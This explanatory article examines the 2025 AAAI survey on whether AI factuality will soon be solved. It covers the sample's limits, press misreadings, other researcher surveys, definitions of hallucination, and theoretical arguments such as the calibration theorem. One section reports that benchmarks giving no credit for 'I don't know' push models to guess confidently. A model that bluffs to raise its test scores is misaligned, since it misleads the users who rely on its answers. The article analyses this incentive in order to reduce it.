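# What AI researchers say in surveys about whether scaling can solve factuality

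## What the AAAI survey asked and what it found

About 60% of the AI researchers who answered a survey question about it disagreed that the factuality or trustworthiness of AI systems would soon be solved. The survey gathered answers from 475 people, most of them academics, for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Journalists quote the 60% figure because it seems to settle, on the authority of researchers instead of company executives, whether chatbots such as ChatGPT will soon stop making things up. AAAI's summary of the factuality answers reports no question connecting them to doubts about scaling, the industry's main way of improving such systems, though some journalists present the two as one finding.

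Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters (the numbers inside the model that are adjusted during training) while keeping the same basic methods. The models here are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

Under AAAI's definition, an AI system is factual if it "refrains from outputting false statements". Taken literally, this requires a system only to avoid errors, so a chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" would be perfectly factual. Researchers call this abstention, and how they count it matters a good deal when they compare models.

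A hallucination is a false or made-up statement that a model presents as fact. People disagree about both the word and its exact scope. The University of Edinburgh warns in its guidance that the word falsely suggests human activity and shifts responsibility away from the developers. Trustworthiness is the broadest of these terms, and AAAI uses it to mean factuality plus understandability, robustness (roughly, how little a model's outputs change when its training data change slightly) and respect for human values.

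### How AAAI ran the study

Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who was then AAAI's president, picked 24 experienced AI researchers for a panel. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online, with monthly calls and one full-day meeting in January 2025. The resulting report has 17 chapters, on topics from reasoning to geopolitics. Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia chaired the chapter on factuality and trustworthiness.

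Most of each chapter is the panel's own account of the history, current work and open problems, and the survey results appear at the end on a page headed "Community Opinion". The two are easy to confuse, and the panel did so at the top of Kautz's chapter when it wrote that "most scientists are pessimistic" about a solution in the near future. It based this on the 60% figure, which describes the people who answered AAAI's questions on this topic, not scientists in general.

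Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research environment. About 20% were students. Of all respondents, 53% were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. Rossi wrote that AAAI wanted the opinion of its entire community, but her introduction does not include the number of people invited, so the response rate can't be calculated from it. For the survey's date, it gives only the span of the project.

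In the reasoning chapter, 61.8% of respondents said that at least half of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic (built on explicit rules and logic, as much of older AI was). Companies that scale up language models have mostly taken the opposite approach, so a sample drawn from those companies might well have answered the factuality questions differently.

### The answers on factuality

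AAAI reports these results from the factuality questions:

| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic to the respondent's own research | over 75% relevant or very relevant |
| New neural network architectures, to improve factuality | 73% important or very important |
| External fact-checking tools, to improve factuality | 70% important or very important |
| New neural network architectures, to improve trustworthiness | 77% important or very important |
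| Models that describe their reasoning, to improve trustworthiness | 70% important or very important |
| Understandable models in place of neural networks, to improve trustworthiness | 61% important or very important |
| Human-like personalities, to improve trustworthiness | 24% important |
| "Trustworthiness as currently formulated is ill-defined" | 59% agreed |
| Factuality or trustworthiness will soon be solved | around 60% disagreed |

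The survey offered six approaches to improving factuality. Two are in the table. The other four were reinforcement (rewarding a model for good answers during training), improving data quality, data curation, and synthetic training (using machine-made examples). AAAI says only that these four "found support".

Respondents could also add comments. One comment AAAI reports is that work should focus "on risk and mitigation rather than on 'solving'" the two problems. Another is that a system's trustworthiness depends on the domain and on what its users are trying to do. Both comments question the premise of the 60% question. Someone who thinks of false statements as a risk to manage would disagree that the problem will soon be solved, but could still expect the risk to fall a long way.

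### The remedies under discussion

Kautz's chapter starts by explaining that language models rebuild facts when needed from information spread across the whole network, rather than looking them up in a fixed store. The panel calls this reconstructive memory. It is why a model can cite an article that nobody wrote, with a plausible author, journal and year. Most of the chapter's remedies either improve what goes into that memory or supplement it with something more reliable.

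The panel describes fine-tuning as still the main approach. Fine-tuning means training a model further after its general training. Developers may use documents from a particular field, or ratings of the model's answers by thousands of people. The raters are expensive, and much research aims to reduce the number needed.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a conventional search program collects documents relevant to a question, and the model writes its answer from those documents instead of from memory alone. The answer can be no better than what the search returns. The panel notes that a model using the open web as its source can repeat errors and even satire.

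A model can also hand parts of the job to other software, such as a calculator, a citation index or a formal planning program. In a related method, a developer writes rules that any acceptable answer must satisfy, and a program rejects answers that break them. Amazon Web Services already offered a version of this when the panel wrote. The method works much better for questions with rules that somebody can write down, such as an insurer's refund policy, than for open-ended ones.

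Step-by-step prompting, or chain-of-thought, breaks a question into smaller parts for the model to work through. Often, in one of the steps, the model checks its tentative conclusions for hallucinations. This check is less independent than a rule check or a database lookup because the model is reviewing its own work.

Scaling is not among the chapter's remedies or the survey's six approaches, so respondents could not rate it against the alternatives. The chapter's text uses the word only once, when it says that the cost of human raters is a bottleneck "for scaling AI systems". The nearest evidence of respondents' views on scaling is that 73% wanted research on new architectures, meaning new ways of building the network itself. This suggests that many of them thought present designs fall short. But calling a line of research important is a weaker claim than calling it necessary, and nearly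 as many, 70%, favoured fact-checking tools that work with the designs already in use.

### What "soon" and "solved" leave open

AAAI's factuality chapter only paraphrases the 60% question, and no public copy of the questionnaire has been found. The panel quotes survey statements word for word in other chapters, so the omission is probably an editing accident. Without the exact wording, several things are unclear.

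The summary doesn't define "soon," so a respondent could have meant two years, which are nearly up, or ten, in which case nobody can check the forecast before the mid-2030s.

"Solved" has no threshold either. The panel writes that a factual system "does not output erroneous information". If respondents took this strictly, a single false statement would count as failure, a standard no encyclopedia meets. On that reading, it is odd that as many as 40% did not disagree. The panel uses a different measure as evidence that the problem is "far from solved". The best models of December 2024 answered fewer than half the questions correctly on SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of short factual questions (the chapter credits it to Google). That score measures how much a model gets right, so a model could score badly by abstaining, without making any false statements.

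Around 60% of respondents disagreed that "either factuality or trustworthiness" would soon be solved. This could describe one question about both problems or two questions with similar results. The difference matters because 59% also thought trustworthiness was ill-defined, and people probably wouldn't expect a quick solution to a problem they consider ill-defined. If there was only one question, some of the pessimism may have been about trustworthiness rather than factuality.

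Some of the 40% who did not disagree may have been neutral rather than optimistic. AAAI gives the full breakdown of answers for two statements in its chapter on evaluating AI systems, and between 17% and 25% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with them. If the factuality question had the same format and a similar share of neutral answers, about 15% to 23% of respondents expected a solution soon. This is a guess based on other questions, but it would make the result more pessimistic than the headline figure.

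### How many people the 60% stands for

The survey's 475 respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, though news reports usually present its percentages as shares of all 475. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). *AI Perception vs. Reality*, Brooks's chapter on public perceptions of AI, reports that 36% answered its questions. Kautz's chapter doesn't report a percentage.

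The percentages in two more chapters suggest how many people answered their questions. The chapter on AI agents gives figures such as 68.86% and 54.49%, which match 115 and 91 people out of 167. The figures in the ethics chapter fit a total of 160. Those totals are about 35% and 34% of the sample. Factuality may have drawn more interest than agents or robots, but between 147 people (31%) and 261 (55%) seems a reasonable guess for the number who answered the factuality questions.

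For a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error on a 60% result is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n).

| Share who answered | People | People who disagreed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 147 | about 88 | ±7.9 points |
| 36% | 171 | about 103 | ±7.3 points |
| 55% | 261 | about 157 | ±5.9 points |
| 100% | 475 | 285 | ±4.4 points |

Even in the smallest case, the range is about 52% to 68%, which is still a majority. "Around 60%" may therefore mean about a hundred people, which is fewer than most readers of the headlines would assume but enough to show which way the respondents leaned.

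The larger worry is that this was not a random sample, because people who chose the factuality questions may think differently from people who skipped them. The formula accounts only for chance variation, not for this bias, which both Brooks's chapter and the one on embodied AI warn about. If 147 people answered, the majority would disappear across the full 475 if fewer than about 46% of those who skipped the topic would have disagreed. With 261 answers, that threshold falls to about 38%. The people who skipped the topic would therefore need to be noticeably more hopeful than those who answered, which is possible, but the report gives no reason to expect it.

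More than three quarters of respondents said the topic was relevant to their own research, and it is hard to say which way this biases the results. These researchers know the difficulties better than most, and their living depends on the problem staying open, both of which could make them more pessimistic. They may also see promising results before others do, which could make them more optimistic.

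### The separate question about scaling

AAAI asked about scaling in the chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Of the respondents, 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

This answer about AGI does not show whether researchers think scaling can solve factuality, because AGI requires far more than accurate statements. A researcher could believe that larger models will make very few factual errors and still doubt that they will ever plan, invent or learn as people do. Another could expect scaling to produce AGI that still makes factual errors, since people often say false things and a machine could presumably match them while doing the same. Respondents also chose their topics, so the groups that produced the 76% and 60% figures may overlap only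 in part.

Press coverage combined the two results almost immediately. TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough for Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* reported both in a single sentence about 475 researchers. It described the 60% as doubting that "problems such as inaccuracies" could be solved soon, and omitted trustworthiness.

A longer example is Times of Ahmedabad's *Gen AI's Accuracy Problems Aren't Going Away Anytime Soon, Researchers Say* (2025). The *Times of Ahmedabad* is a blog, and it names neither the reporter nor the outlet that first ran the piece. The reporter gives the 60% result, and in the next paragraph describes the industry's optimism that scaling up existing models will make them more accurate and reduce hallucinations. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, then calls that hope "always a little bit overly optimistic"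 and adds that he has seen no evidence that highly factual models are close. The 76% figure comes later. Each statement is accurate enough, but someone reading them in order will conclude that the survey found that scaling won't cure hallucination. That judgement is Thickstun's own, and he was neither a member of the panel nor one of its listed contributors.

Other outlets changed the AGI result in smaller ways. AAAI asked about current AI approaches in general, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the question as being about large language models. TechSpot fairly described scaling as adding computing power and data to current models, but gave the 76% as a share of all 475 researchers. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* wrote of "a panel of hundreds", merging the 24 panellists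 with the survey's respondents. An Agence France-Presse report in Fortune (2025) kept closer to the question and contrasted the result with company leaders' forecasts that AGI was near.

Coverage of the factuality chapter varied mostly in tone. Search Engine Journal's *AI Researchers Warn* told marketers there were "no quick solutions in sight". Shein (2025), in *How Can AI Be Used Safely?*, wrote more modestly that "some AI experts" were pessimistic. A survey of this size supports that wording better than the panel's own "most scientists".

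AAAI later returned to the factuality chapter in a video discussion, which Smith (2026) announced on 14 July 2026 in *AAAI presidential panel*. The speakers were Kautz, Kush Varshney of IBM, and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, who also sat on the original panel, with Rossi as moderator. The discussion may have taken place months before the announcement, because Underline's webinar listing, *The Future of AI Research* (2025), dates it 17 November 2025. In his outline, Smith calls preventing false outputs "AI's toughest problem" and lists the same four remedies that headed the 2025 chapter: fine-tuning, retrieval, output verification and simpler models. Neither the announcement nor the listing quotes the speakers, so they offer no evidence that Kautz or Etzioni had changed their minds.

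## What other surveys of researchers add

In May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* asked about scaling much more directly than anything in AAAI's factuality chapter. Only 17% agreed with the strong claim that scaling up existing methods, with whatever computing power and data might become available before 2100, would be enough "to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP".

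This wording is clearer than AAAI's. It specifies scaling as the means, and it allows for resources that might not arrive until the end of the century, so nobody had to disagree just because progress could be slow. "Practically solve" is also a lower standard than never making a false statement.

But the claim doesn't mention factuality, and the word "any" makes it very broad. Someone who thought scaling would cure false statements but would never give good translations for languages with few written texts had to disagree. Everyone who agreed also had to think scaling would be enough for factuality, assuming they counted it as an important problem. So the share who held that view in 2022 was at least about 17%, and it could have been much higher.

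Michael and colleagues reported answers only from the 327 respondents who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of the people eligible. Of these respondents, 73% worked in academia and 58% were in the United States, and they had most often heard of the survey through Twitter. The scale had no neutral option, and the percentages leave out the few who called a question ill-posed or said they didn't know enough, so 83% of those who took a side disagreed, at least weakly.

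The sample's tilt toward academics probably lowered the 17% figure. Among academics, 82% agreed that private firms have too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of industry researchers. People who agreed also tended to think the field focuses too much on scale. AAAI's sample had a similar tilt, so the two surveys may share a bias.

Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement. For the scaling claim, the average guess was 47%, 30 points too high and the largest error in the survey. Uncertainty may explain some of this error, since respondents chose among five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and random guesses would average 50%. But they made similar mistakes on other questions. They guessed that 58% would say the field focuses too much on scaling, and 72% did. They also expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer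 to where the next decade's most influential advances would come from, but the largest group, 33%, chose better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks.

Even people inside the field had overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling. Journalists and investors, who mostly hear from the companies doing the scaling, were unlikely to judge it better. In AAAI's later survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI. The 2022 answers suggest that most researchers never had faith in scaling, rather than losing it after some disappointing models, although the two surveys drew on different people and asked about different goals.

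### Factual questions and truthful explanations

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, including AAAI's conference, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. By then, researchers had had almost a year to see ChatGPT's mistakes. About 15% of those contacted took part. The results appeared in a journal in October 2025.

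None of the items they report is about whether models will stop making false statements, but three of their 39 milestones involve answering factual questions. The first was to answer any "easily Googleable" factoid question better than an expert who also has internet access, such as what the poison in oleander is. The second was to do the same for open-ended questions, such as why the lights dim when the microwave starts. The third was to give good answers to questions with no definite answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct.

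Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The published chart shows the three factual milestones among the nearer ones, on a scale marked from 2025 to 2035, and proving publishable theorems on a scale that runs to 2150.

These milestones are less demanding than AAAI's definition of factuality. An AI system could beat an expert and still say false things, since experts do too. The first two also let the system look up its answers, which makes them a poor test of what scaling alone can do. A researcher could therefore expect these milestones within a few years and still tell AAAI that factuality won't soon be solved.

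Grace and colleagues also asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Of the respondents, 61% called this unlikely or very unlikely, and about 20% called it likely or very likely. The question explicitly excludes whether the choice is correct, so a model could name the wrong capital of Australia and still explain accurately how it arrived at that answer. The responses are relevant to trustworthiness, which in AAAI's sense includes being understandable, but hardly relevant to factuality.

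The 86% who thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern were rating a scenario in which AI makes it easy to spread falsehoods, for example through deepfakes. It did not cover a model's own mistakes.

### What researchers mean by hallucination

Researchers who specialise in hallucination don't agree on what would have to be solved. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 first authors of papers on the subject. Of the 24, 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work did so. Kim and colleagues also favour this distinction, but they collected the answers before revealing their view.

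Kim and colleagues' sample of 24 people is very small, but they also audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found four definitions of the term. The right-hand column below shows what each definition would require.

| What counts as a hallucination | Share of papers | What a solution would require |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 40% | No wrong answers, even hedged ones |
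| A confident factual error | 35% | A warning whenever the model may be wrong |
| A departure from a supplied document | 21% | Sticking to the document, even where it is wrong |
| A self-contradiction | 4% | Consistency, even in error |

Researchers also disagree about the word "hallucination". Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and others in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

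Kim and colleagues propose a test to sort a model's errors. They start with a question that the model gets wrong, and ask it again in different words that add no hints. They also vary the instructions and the amount of randomness in how the model picks its words. There are three possible results:

- If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.
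- If no attempt is right, but the model admits uncertainty at least once, they class it as expressed uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination.
- If every attempt is wrong and none admits doubt, the error is a confabulation. The model probably lacks the fact or can't reach it.

The test used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from SimpleQA and a trivia collection. About 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%, while semantic illusions barely changed.

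How well correction worked also depended on the kind of error. Seven methods based on signs of uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only about 4% of the confabulations. Methods that gave the model outside information corrected more of the confabulations, around 20%.

These differences could easily affect a researcher's forecast. A researcher who mainly has semantic illusions in mind may expect easy fixes, because the right answer is already in the model. One who thinks of confabulations will want to know where the missing facts will come from, and might see more training data as part of the answer. Someone who accepts "I don't know" as an answer may think the problem is mostly getting models to express uncertainty. All three could give AAAI different answers about the same model. In the survey of first authors, 19 of the 24 picked the difference between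 lacking a fact and misapplying it as an important way to classify hallucinations.

The categories are less precise than their names make them sound. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The treatment of uncertainty is even more lenient. If a model confidently gives a false answer to the original question but says "I don't know" to one rewording, the error no longer counts as a hallucination, even though the person who asked the original question would still have been misled. Both models are also far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may make these errors in quite different proportions.

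### How well experts have forecast AI progress

Even a perfectly worded survey would measure only what researchers expect. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting, and their results show how much wording matters. They asked some respondents for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and others how likely this was by given years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. When they asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116. AAAI apparently asked about factuality in only one way.

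The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to make such forecasts precise enough to check. Its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy give forecasts every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025). The highlights of its rounds in late 2025 and spring 2026 include no question about hallucination, but they do show how experts' forecasts about AI have turned out.

A report can misdescribe a survey's results even when the question was precise. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, LEAP's report presented one result as the probability of "rapid" AI progress, but the panel had estimated what percentage of panellists in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid. These two numbers can be far apart, because someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance might well expect almost no panellists to say it had happened. LEAP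 corrected its description. AAAI's paraphrase of its factuality question could contain a similar error.

LEAP's experts have tended to forecast too little progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers a round that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard coding test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems, already matching the 2030 forecast. A reader pointed out under the post that the set had only 15 problems, so getting one or two more or fewer than its five correct solutions would have changed the score a lot.

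The next spring, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the round had closed.

Another group did better. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast where various measures would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the results:

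| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

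The forecasters were about right on two of the five tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 points too low on Cybench. They underestimated revenue by nearly half. They were not a typical group of researchers, since the AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this predicted the test scores no more accurately than the rest.

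If AAAI's respondents erred in the same way as LEAP's experts, they were too pessimistic about factuality. I would give this comparison limited weight, because the forecasts that experts got wrong were mostly about scores on particular tests. Companies can work to raise those scores, and a model can improve on all of the tests while still making things up. The closest comparison is probably MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had underestimated progress on it. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test that measures how often a model picks the right answer, not whether it declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

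## The arguments for and against expecting a solution

Survey answers show what researchers expect but rarely why. The fullest arguments come from a handful of executives, academics and theorists who have explained their views publicly. Almost none of the optimists among them expected scale alone to solve factuality.

### What the optimists expected, and by what means

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known forecast in Delhi in June 2023, when Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent South Asian recipes, asked him about hallucinated ingredients. Altman said he thought OpenAI would get the problem "to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that people would no longer be talking about it by then (O'Brien, *Tech experts are starting to doubt...*, 2023). People were still talking about it a good deal when that period ended, between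 December 2024 and June 2025.

Altman predicted a large improvement, not an end to false statements. He didn't name a method, and said only that a model would have to learn when its user wants creativity and when they want perfect accuracy, which sounds more like a matter of training than of size. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was even vaguer in July 2023, when he was optimistic that "over time, AI models can be taught to distinguish fact from fiction".

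Raza Habib, co-founder of the London start-up Humanloop, predicted a solution sooner, "within a year", and also gave an argument for it. *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024) reported his remarks at a conference in April 2024. The article attributes the phrase "obviously solvable" to "AI experts" in general, but it quotes only Habib making the case.

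Habib's argument was about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, about 70 are correct. Habib said that models are "surprisingly well calibrated" after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and that developers then "undo this" by fine-tuning them on human preferences. "So the knowledge is kind of there already," he said, and the remaining job is to preserve it, which he hoped better fine-tuning could do. He also thought that models could be useful without a solution, since people already cope with search engines that return links instead of an answer.

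In their 2025 statements, the leading companies also relied on more than scale. According to Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Anthropic's guide for developers suggests letting a model answer "I don't know", and Google DeepMind researchers were helping to build a system in which AI checks the facts in AI output. Amazon said its filters could catch over 75% of hallucinated responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* lists OpenAI's methods as human feedback, retrieval, fact-checking and tools such as calculators and databases. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (September 2025) rejected the idea that only larger models can avoid hallucinations. In it, OpenAI promised further reductions but gave no date.

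The hope that scaling up existing models will be enough is harder to trace to specific people. The Times of Ahmedabad article attributes it to the industry without naming anyone who holds it.

### Why others doubt it

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien in August 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable" because it is "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". A language model estimates how likely different strings of words are. These estimates work well for spell checking or transcription, where a person supplies the content, but a chatbot uses them to produce the content itself. Bender thinks such models only ever make things up, so any correct result is "by chance".

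This claim is too strong if "by chance" means at random, because large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. But Bender also made the more specific prediction that models tuned to be right more often would still fail, probably on obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, accepted part of the premise in the same article. She said that models are designed to predict the next word, so they will get it wrong at "some rate". She did not say whether that rate could become very small.

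Thickstun's objection, from March 2025, is the only one aimed directly at scaling, and it is based on the results of the previous couple of years. He told the reporter that the technology's progress had shocked him, and that some of the excitement was justified in mathematics and science, where users can check the results. But he complained that general models are poor at retrieving facts consistently, so he used them mostly for work he could do and check himself. His objection is also the easiest to overturn, because better results would be enough. Vincent Conitzer, a member of AAAI's panel, pointed out in the same article that researchers "did not see coming how quickly things have changed recently".

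Amr Awadallah runs Vectara, a company that sells AI tools to businesses and tracks how often chatbots make things up. He told The New York Times' *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (2025) that "despite our best efforts, they will always hallucinate". He had explained why in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* (April 2024). Models train on far more data than they can store, so they have to compress it and fill the gaps by making things up. Larger models could store more, but they would be slower, costlier and worse for the environment.

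That argument is about costs, which change. Awadallah was also working on remedies, including a chatbot that answers from a database of recent news, so he evidently expected the error rate to fall. "Always" is compatible with a rate so low that few users would ever notice an error.

The same difficulty affects a proof from January 2024 by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore. They showed that no language model can learn every function a computer can calculate, so every model must get some questions wrong. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Scientific American that the proof appeared accurate but was too broad to explain why models fail on simple requests. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki accepts that some errors are unavoidable but denies that this explains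 the practical problems. The proof cannot support a forecast because it does not give an error rate, and even one error in a billion answers would be consistent with it.

### How often a base model must err

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives one argument against expecting a solution. Its result applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned.

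Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are the only one for that person. Then about 20% of the birthday mentions in new text of the same kind will be of birthdays that are not in the training text, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A base model learns to match the statistics of its training text. If it matches them well, about 20% of the birthdays it produces will also be new. The training text doesn't show which of these are true, and only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of them will be false.

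In its simplest form, the theorem holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The model is calibrated in a special sense: it produces statements about as often as they occur in real text. Any departure from this lowers the bound.
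- The facts are arbitrary, so nobody could work out the unseen ones from the seen ones. This excludes arithmetic.
- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- No unseen statement is much more likely to be true, or to turn up in text, than another.
- The training documents are independent samples from an unchanging world. They contain no errors and at most one fact each, and the model writes without a prompt.

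Most of the conditions in the last item make the task easier, so Kalai and Vempala expect real models to do worse. They acknowledge that some features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might help real models do better.

The formula doesn't quite work for the birthday example, because with 364 false dates for every true one, the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which is more than the 20% it is subtracted from. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a version for arbitrary facts that works much better for birthdays and allows for prompts and "I don't know" answers. In that version the term is 2/364, about half a point. With 100 million training examples, the allowance for chance subtracts another 1.5 points. A perfectly calibrated base model would therefore get at least about 18% wrong, close to the 20% that Kalai and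 colleagues use as their rule of thumb.

More data would not necessarily lower this rate. It would repeat some facts that the model had seen only once, but it would also add new facts that appear once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items seen exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text.

*Innovation* (2026) points out that if unseen facts are equally likely to be true but not equally likely to be mentioned, only a weaker form of the theorem applies. That form guarantees nothing once the training collection is large enough, although errors can still persist.

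Other errors could well shrink with scale. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references to books and articles, because real references usually appear in many places. They suggest that invented references may come from limited capacity, an explanation close to Awadallah's. If so, larger models would have an advantage. OpenAI says that spelling errors disappear with scale but that a pet's birthday stays unpredictable.

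A different method can fix some errors. The model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The theorem also fits Bender's prediction about obscure matters. A base model has to make errors on facts that appear only once in the training text, and such facts are likely to be hard for readers to check.

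Habib's wish to preserve calibration need not conflict with Kalai and Vempala's proof that calibrated models hallucinate, because they use the word differently. Habib meant that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, while Kalai and Vempala meant that a model's output matches the statistics of real text. A fine-tuned model could give up the second kind of calibration and keep the first by assigning its best guess at a birthday a 1-in-365 chance and declining to answer.

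OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which both papers reprint, support Habib's account of the problem. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated in his sense before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But Vempala told Scientific American that models that give up the other kind of calibration might write formulaically and repeat words more often than a person would.

### Why fine-tuned models still guess

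If the theorem covers only base models, fine-tuning ought to be able to remove the errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't because of how models are tested. Developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

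"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the instructions to each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model with confidence p answers, its expected score is p − 3(1 − p). At 60% confidence, that is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

| Confidence in the answer | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a 3-point penalty |
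|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Answering pays only above 75%. For any other threshold t, the right penalty is t/(1 − t), which comes to 1 point for 50% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper's own list gives 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

OpenAI illustrates the argument with two of its models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Different marking schemes would give these scores per 100 questions:

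| Marking scheme | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 point off per error | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 points off per error | −201 | −56 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the model that made almost three times as many errors scores higher. With either penalty, both models score lower than one that never answers. The second comparison is a little unfair, because the models weren't told about a penalty and might have abstained more often if they had been.

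In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which shares its title with the paper, Vempala (2025) gave a diagnosis similar to Habib's but with a more specific cause. Vempala argued that developers penalise "I don't know" as heavily as an error during training, which teaches the model to guess with confidence.

### Perfect accuracy and false statements

Both sides can quote OpenAI's announcement of this research. It says that accuracy "will never reach 100%" because some questions have no answer that a model could find, whatever its size or search ability. It also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both statements can be true, since abstaining lowers accuracy without adding errors.

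Some news outlets reported only the first half. According to The Decoder's headline, OpenAI said ChatGPT would always make things up, and heise online's *OpenAI Paper* called hallucinations "apparently unavoidable".

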